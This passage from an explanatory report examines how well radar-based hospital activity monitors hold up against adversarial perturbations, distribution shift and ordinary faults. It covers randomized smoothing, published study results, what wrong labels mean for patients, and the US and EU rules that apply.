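For three of the four classes, the noise would have to be larger than the signal. A network can sometimes still tell the classes apart, because it can combine 256 readings. With 11.7 counts of added noise, an empty-room window would have a total standard deviation of about 12.6 counts and a walking window about 17.2. An estimate of the standard deviation from 256 independent readings is typically off by less than one count, so the two would still be easy to distinguish. Breathing, at about 44 counts, would be even easier to distinguish. It therefore looks possible to guarantee that a perturbation of 1.70 counts could not change "no vital signs" to "lying on bed", at least for recordings like these.

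The larger bounds require more noise, and because the patient's activity isn't known in advance, the system has to add the same noise to every window. With the 29.1 counts needed for walking, the totals for an empty room and a walker would be 29.5 and 31.7 counts, and a classifier that relied on variation alone would confuse them about one time in five. With the 175 counts needed for turning, a turn would still be visible, but the totals for an empty room and a person breathing would be 175 and 180 counts, a difference smaller than the estimate's typical error of about 8 counts. A network that detects a regular rhythm might do better, but covering the turning bound would probably remove much of the system's ability to tell whether anyone is in the bed.

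This drawback arises partly because perturbations are measured by Euclidean length, so the guarantee also covers a jump of 27 counts in a single reading. The GE bounds did not allow such a jump. The variance check has a smaller drawback because its guarantee applies directly to the bound on each reading.

Smoothing also takes a lot of computing, because the system has to estimate p from the noisy copies. Cohen and colleagues used 100,000 copies per photograph and accepted a 0.1% chance of a false guarantee. Even if all 100,000 copies agree, the method can guarantee at most 3.8σ, so an empty room would need at least 7.1 counts of noise. With only 100 copies, the limit is 1.5σ and the noise would have to rise to about 18 counts. GE's 2016 system updated its report every 20 seconds, so 100,000 copies would require 5,000 classifications a second for each bed, which may be feasible for such a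 small network but not on a cheap sensor.

The network also has to be trained on noisy recordings, or it will misclassify the copies. The protection comes from the vote, since this training alone did not defend the Strathclyde networks. The defence also reduces accuracy. On ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, Cohen and colleagues' network classified 67% of images correctly at the lowest noise level in their summary, and 49% of its answers were both correct and guaranteed up to a length of 0.5. At the highest noise level, it classified 44% correctly, and 12% of its answers were both correct and guaranteed up to a length of 3.

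When the vote is close, the system gives no answer, which happened for 12% of the photographs with 100 copies and 1% with 10,000. An attacker can choose a perturbation that splits the vote, so that the monitor repeatedly gives no answer. The hospital would then have to decide whether the monitor should call a nurse in such cases. Smoothing also guarantees only that the answer stays the same, so if the network already mistakes a quiet sleeper for an empty room, smoothing can make that mistake as stable as a correct answer.

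## What studies and records from hospitals show

### Tests in hospital rooms and care centres

The study closest to a working ward comes from Ghent University and imec, a Belgian research centre. The team used two radars to record people in a real hospital room and in a test home arranged to resemble one. According to Samimi Fard, Mashhadigholamali and colleagues (2026), in *Lightweight FMCW radar framework for human activity recognition under limited data conditions*, 29 people performed ten activities, and the best network classified the activities with 95% accuracy. According to imec's *A dataset for Patient Activity Recognition using Radar Sensors*, the hospital recordings include elderly people, some of whom used a walking stick or a walker. imec does not describe the participants as patients.

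The 95% figure applies to the environment where the network was trained. In a familiar environment, a network that used range–Doppler frames also correctly classified 93% to 95% of the activities of people who were not in its training data. Accuracy fell much more in new environments. A network that used micro-Doppler spectrograms was about 78% accurate in the environment where it was trained and 62% accurate in another. When the team tested it with the radar in a different position, its accuracy was 73%.

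Braeunig, Mejdani and colleagues report higher accuracy on an easier test in *Radar-based Recognition of Activities of Daily Living in the Palliative Care Context*. They wanted an objective measure of how much palliative patients can still do for themselves, which clinicians now judge from observation and patients' own reports. In a laboratory, 14 healthy participants with an average age of 29 lay in a hospital bed and made five types of movement, including turning over, sitting up and drinking from a cup. Using distance, angle and speed, the network classified 99.8% of 1,145 movements correctly. With speed alone, which is closer to what the GE sensor measures, accuracy fell to 98.5%, mainly because the network sometimes mistook turning over for sitting up with the help of an overhead handle.

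Each person made every movement at least 15 times, and Braeunig and colleagues do not report keeping each person's repetitions together when they split the data into training and test sets. The network may therefore have been tested on people it had trained on. The team also cut each movement out of the recording by hand, whereas a monitor on a ward would have to detect where a movement starts and ends. They warn that patients may move differently from the volunteers, and they plan to test the system on patients.

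A larger study, *Data portability for activities of daily living and fall detection in different environments* (Shah, Tahir and colleagues, 2022), included older people. It covered 99 people in nine rooms, four at the University of Glasgow and five at a residential centre and a day centre for older people. Classifiers trained on younger people at the university and tested on older people at the centres had an average accuracy of between 56% and 74%. When the same kinds of classifier were trained on older people at one centre and tested on those at the other, average accuracy rose to between 73% and 83%. The best network in that test reached 88%.

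Accuracy varied widely between individuals. At the day centre, one classifier correctly identified every activity of two people but less than 20% of another person's. A hospital that knew only the average accuracy could easily give this monitor to a patient for whom it barely works. Age may not explain the whole loss of accuracy, because the older people were also in different rooms from the younger ones. The team could not ask older people to fall, so nobody tested whether the system detects their falls, although Shah and colleagues recommend the system for care centres.

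Samimi Fard and colleagues tested classes that would suit a ward better, including an empty room, lying on the bed and lying on the floor. Their network was up to 92% accurate, but they recorded only three healthy people in one bedroom.

### What an unfamiliar patient or a moved bed costs

A radar measures only the part of a movement that goes towards it or away from it. If a body part moves at speed v, and the movement makes an angle θ with the line to the radar, the Doppler shift is

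f = 2v cos θ / λ

where λ is the wavelength. At 60 degrees the shift is half as large as for a movement straight towards the radar, and at 90 degrees it is zero. A chest that rises by 5 millimetres at an angle of 60 degrees therefore looks to the radar like one that rises by 2.5 millimetres. Someone who moves the bed, tilts the sensor or helps the patient onto one side can change this angle without touching the software.

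Chelouche, Dobias and colleagues (2026), in *Parameter-Efficient Adaptation of Self-Supervised Vision Backbones Survives Distribution Shift in Radar Micro-Doppler*, measured the effect of several changes in conditions. They used the Glasgow recordings and MAD, a French dataset of 100 volunteers aged 18 to 60. They tested on people who were not in the training data, except in the test of a new direction of movement, where the network had trained on the same people moving towards and away from the radar. They trained a network called ResNet50 under one set of conditions, then kept its filters fixed and fitted a new last step using ten labelled examples of each activity from the new conditions.

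The table puts their results beside the imec result and two of the attacks described earlier.

| What changed | Network | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older people | ResNet50, Glasgow data | 94.6% | 79.1% |
| People moving across the beam instead of along it | ResNet50, MAD data | 97.9% | 79.4% |
| Radar, room, people and signal processing together | ResNet50, trained on Glasgow data and tested on MAD | 94.6% | 33.1% |
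| Environment | imec spectrogram network | 78% | 62% |
| BIM attack on every window | GE network | 92.2% | 41.9% |
| PGD attack on every spectrogram | Larger Strathclyde network | 86% | 0% |

The networks, activities and recordings differ, so small differences between rows mean little, but the white-box attacks harmed performance far more than a change of age group or direction did. Only changing the radar, room, people and processing all at once had an effect comparable to the attack on the GE network.

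The first three rows also depend on the ten labelled examples. Without them, the best method Chelouche and colleagues tried was 47.2% accurate on people moving across the beam. When they moved from one dataset to the other, no method did better than 29.4%, the accuracy they would have got by always choosing the most common activity. A hospital could record ten examples of each activity when it installs a monitor, but it is unlikely to do so for every new patient or every time someone moves a bed.

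Part of the loss is avoidable. Chelouche and colleagues took a network trained on ordinary photographs and adapted it to radar by training a number of weights equal to 3% of the network's total. This raised accuracy from 33.1% to 66.9% on the new dataset and from 79.4% to 83.6% on people moving across the beam, but it slightly lowered accuracy for older people, to 77.5%.

The total loss of accuracy over a year also depends on how often each problem occurs. If a bed stands at an unfamiliar angle for a tenth of the time, and this lowers accuracy by 18.5 percentage points, as in the second row, average accuracy falls by 1.85 points. The BIM attack lowers accuracy by about 50 points while it lasts, so an attacker would have to run it on every bed for 53 minutes a day to lower the average as much. A ward would therefore probably lose more accuracy to moved beds and unfamiliar patients than to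 attackers, because attackers are much rarer.

### Why average accuracy can miss a chosen error

The calculation above treats all errors alike, but an attacker can choose the error, the patient and the time. For example, an attack could make the monitor report that a confused patient is asleep while they leave the bed. On a ward with 30 beds, an hour-long attack on one bed affects one of the day's 720 bed-hours, so even if every answer in that hour is wrong, the ward's accuracy for the day falls by only 0.14 percentage points. Harmless mix-ups between sitting up and turning over could easily cause a bigger drop.

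Zhou, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Corruption Robustness Analysis of Radar Micro-Doppler Classification for Human Activity Recognition*, make the same distinction. They call a network's average performance under accidental faults its corruption robustness. It can be written as

Σ P(c) A(c)

where P(c) is the probability of fault c, A(c) is the accuracy when it occurs, and the sum covers all the faults. Nobody knows how often each fault occurs in practice, so Zhou and colleagues give them equal weight. Adversarial robustness is instead the accuracy under the worst change within a bound. An accident that happens once in a million hours has almost no effect on the average, but an attacker who can cause it at will doesn't have to wait for it.

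Zhou and colleagues tested nine kinds of fault on the Glasgow recordings and on recordings of swimmers. Some represent natural variation, such as a person moving more slowly. Others represent faults in the system, such as lost readings or added noise. They compared each network with an ordinarily trained one called ResNet-18 by dividing the number of errors that the two made under the same fault:

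error ratio = errors of the tested network / errors of ResNet-18

On the Glasgow data, adversarial training gave an average ratio of 0.73, where anything below 1 is an improvement. It lowered accuracy on unaltered recordings by only one percentage point, from 95.8% to 94.8%. A manufacturer could therefore have good reason to use it even if nobody attacks the monitor.

The cadence–velocity diagram, which gave the Strathclyde networks their best protection against PGD, did worse, with an average ratio of 1.30. It roughly halved the errors caused by added noise but doubled those caused by missing readings. A manufacturer who chose this input to protect against attacks could get a monitor that fails more often when the sensor connection is poor.

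Zhou and colleagues also used heatmaps to show that ResNet-18 often relied on the background of the spectrogram instead of the person. In the swimming recordings, it recognised floating from the background. A network that learns the background of one room is likely to do badly in another, which might explain some of the losses in the imec and Glasgow tests. Shah and colleagues filtered out reflections from stationary objects such as walls and furniture, but this kind of filter leaves noise and moving objects in the signal.

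### What a wrong label does to a patient

The error that most worries Yang and colleagues, classifying "no vital signs" as "lying on bed", is most dangerous where a hospital has replaced attached monitors with radar or uses radar to justify fewer visits. In intensive care, an electrocardiogram or a pulse oximeter would normally set off its own alarm if a patient's heart stopped. On a general ward, a patient monitored only by radar might not get help until the next visit. If a nurse visits every two hours and the emergency happens at a random time, the average delay is one hour.

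A missed fall is less immediately dangerous, but Ratto, Trinh and colleagues (2026), in *Radar-Based Fall Detection for Assisted Living*, point out that a long time on the floor increases complications even after a mild fall. Another patient in the room or a pressure mat beside the bed could raise the alarm, but a patient in a single room without a mat depends on staff looking in.

False alarms are easier to catch, because the nurse who answers one can see that the patient is fine, but there are many of them. Ratto and colleagues simulated falls and other movements in a furnished room and trained small CNNs to tell them apart. A network that received a single range–Doppler image, with no information about timing, was 89.4% accurate on a test set that was half falls. It detected 95.1% of the falls but classified 16.3% of the other movements as falls.

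Falls are much rarer in a hospital. If one in every 1,000 movements the system checks is a fall, the network would raise about 163 false alarms for each real fall. Ratto and colleagues' best network used spectrograms and raised no false alarms on 288 harmless movements. But with so few examples, its true false-alarm rate could still be about 1%, or ten false alarms for each fall. The simulation left out noise, and its harmless movements included a baseball swing but not turning over in bed, so the rates on a ward could be quite different.

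Staff who receive many false alarms may answer them more slowly or turn the monitor off. An attacker could exploit this by causing false alarms for several days, until nobody responds. This might be easier than hiding one particular emergency, because the attacker doesn't need to know when an emergency will happen.

For pressure ulcers, the harmful error is classifying a still patient as turning. The GE network did this in 4.7% of "lying on bed" windows even without an attack. At that rate, a monitor that classifies activity ten times a second would make this error about 1,700 times an hour. If a single "turning" classification reset the timer for the next reminder, the reminder might never come. A vote over two minutes of classifications would remove many of these errors, but an attacker who changed the result of one vote every two hours could still suppress a two-hour reminder while altering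 less than 2% of the recording.

A pressure ulcer usually takes hours to develop, so staff have several chances to notice a wrong activity label. Nurses who turn patients on a fixed schedule and inspect their skin would catch most of these errors. The risk is greater if the hospital drops the schedule and turns patients only when the radar system prompts staff to do so. Nurses on the German wards that tried a bed radar made little use of its activity data, so a wrong label there would probably have changed little.

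### The record of attacks on hospitals

There appears to be no public record of an adversarial-example attack on a working hospital monitor, whether it uses radar or another sensor. This is only weak evidence that none has happened, because staff would not see a small perturbation, and a hospital that keeps only the network's labels could not later tell an attack from an ordinary mistake. Few hospitals use radar to recognise activity, so attackers have had few opportunities.

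The well-known attacks on hospitals use ransomware or steal patient records, and neither requires fooling a classifier. Ransomware attackers encrypt a hospital's files and demand money to restore them, so they want the hospital to notice. In May 2017, the WannaCry ransomware disrupted hospitals across England and led them to cancel thousands of appointments.

These intrusions still show that outsiders can reach hospital computers, including the kind that might run a radar monitor. If an intruder stopped the monitor, staff could respond to the blank screen by checking patients more often, but a plausible false label would give them no reason to.

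### What US and EU rules ask for

The rules depend on what the manufacturer sells the product for. A sensor sold only to find empty rooms may not count as a medical device, but one sold to warn staff that a patient has stopped breathing almost certainly does. In the United States, section 524B of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act covers medical devices that contain software and can connect to the internet. Their manufacturers must have a plan for finding and fixing security weaknesses, supply updates, and list the devices' software components. In its guidance, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) also asks for an analysis of possible threats and the results of security tests. Its January 2025 draft guidance on AI-enabled devices includes inputs designed to deceive a model among the threats to consider.

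The EU's Medical Device Regulation requires manufacturers to take account of information security when they develop software, and to set minimum requirements for the hospital's computers and networks. Article 15 of the EU's AI Act requires measures, where appropriate, to protect systems that the Act classes as high-risk against adversarial examples and tampered training data. It also requires these systems to withstand errors and faults in their surroundings as far as possible, which would include many of the ordinary failures described above.

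None of these laws specifies a bound for the perturbations or the accuracy a network must keep under attack. A manufacturer could therefore report good results against changes of one count and leave out changes of five. An assessor would need to ask how large the tested changes were compared with the signal, whether the attacker knew the network's weights, and whether the test included patients and rooms new to the network.
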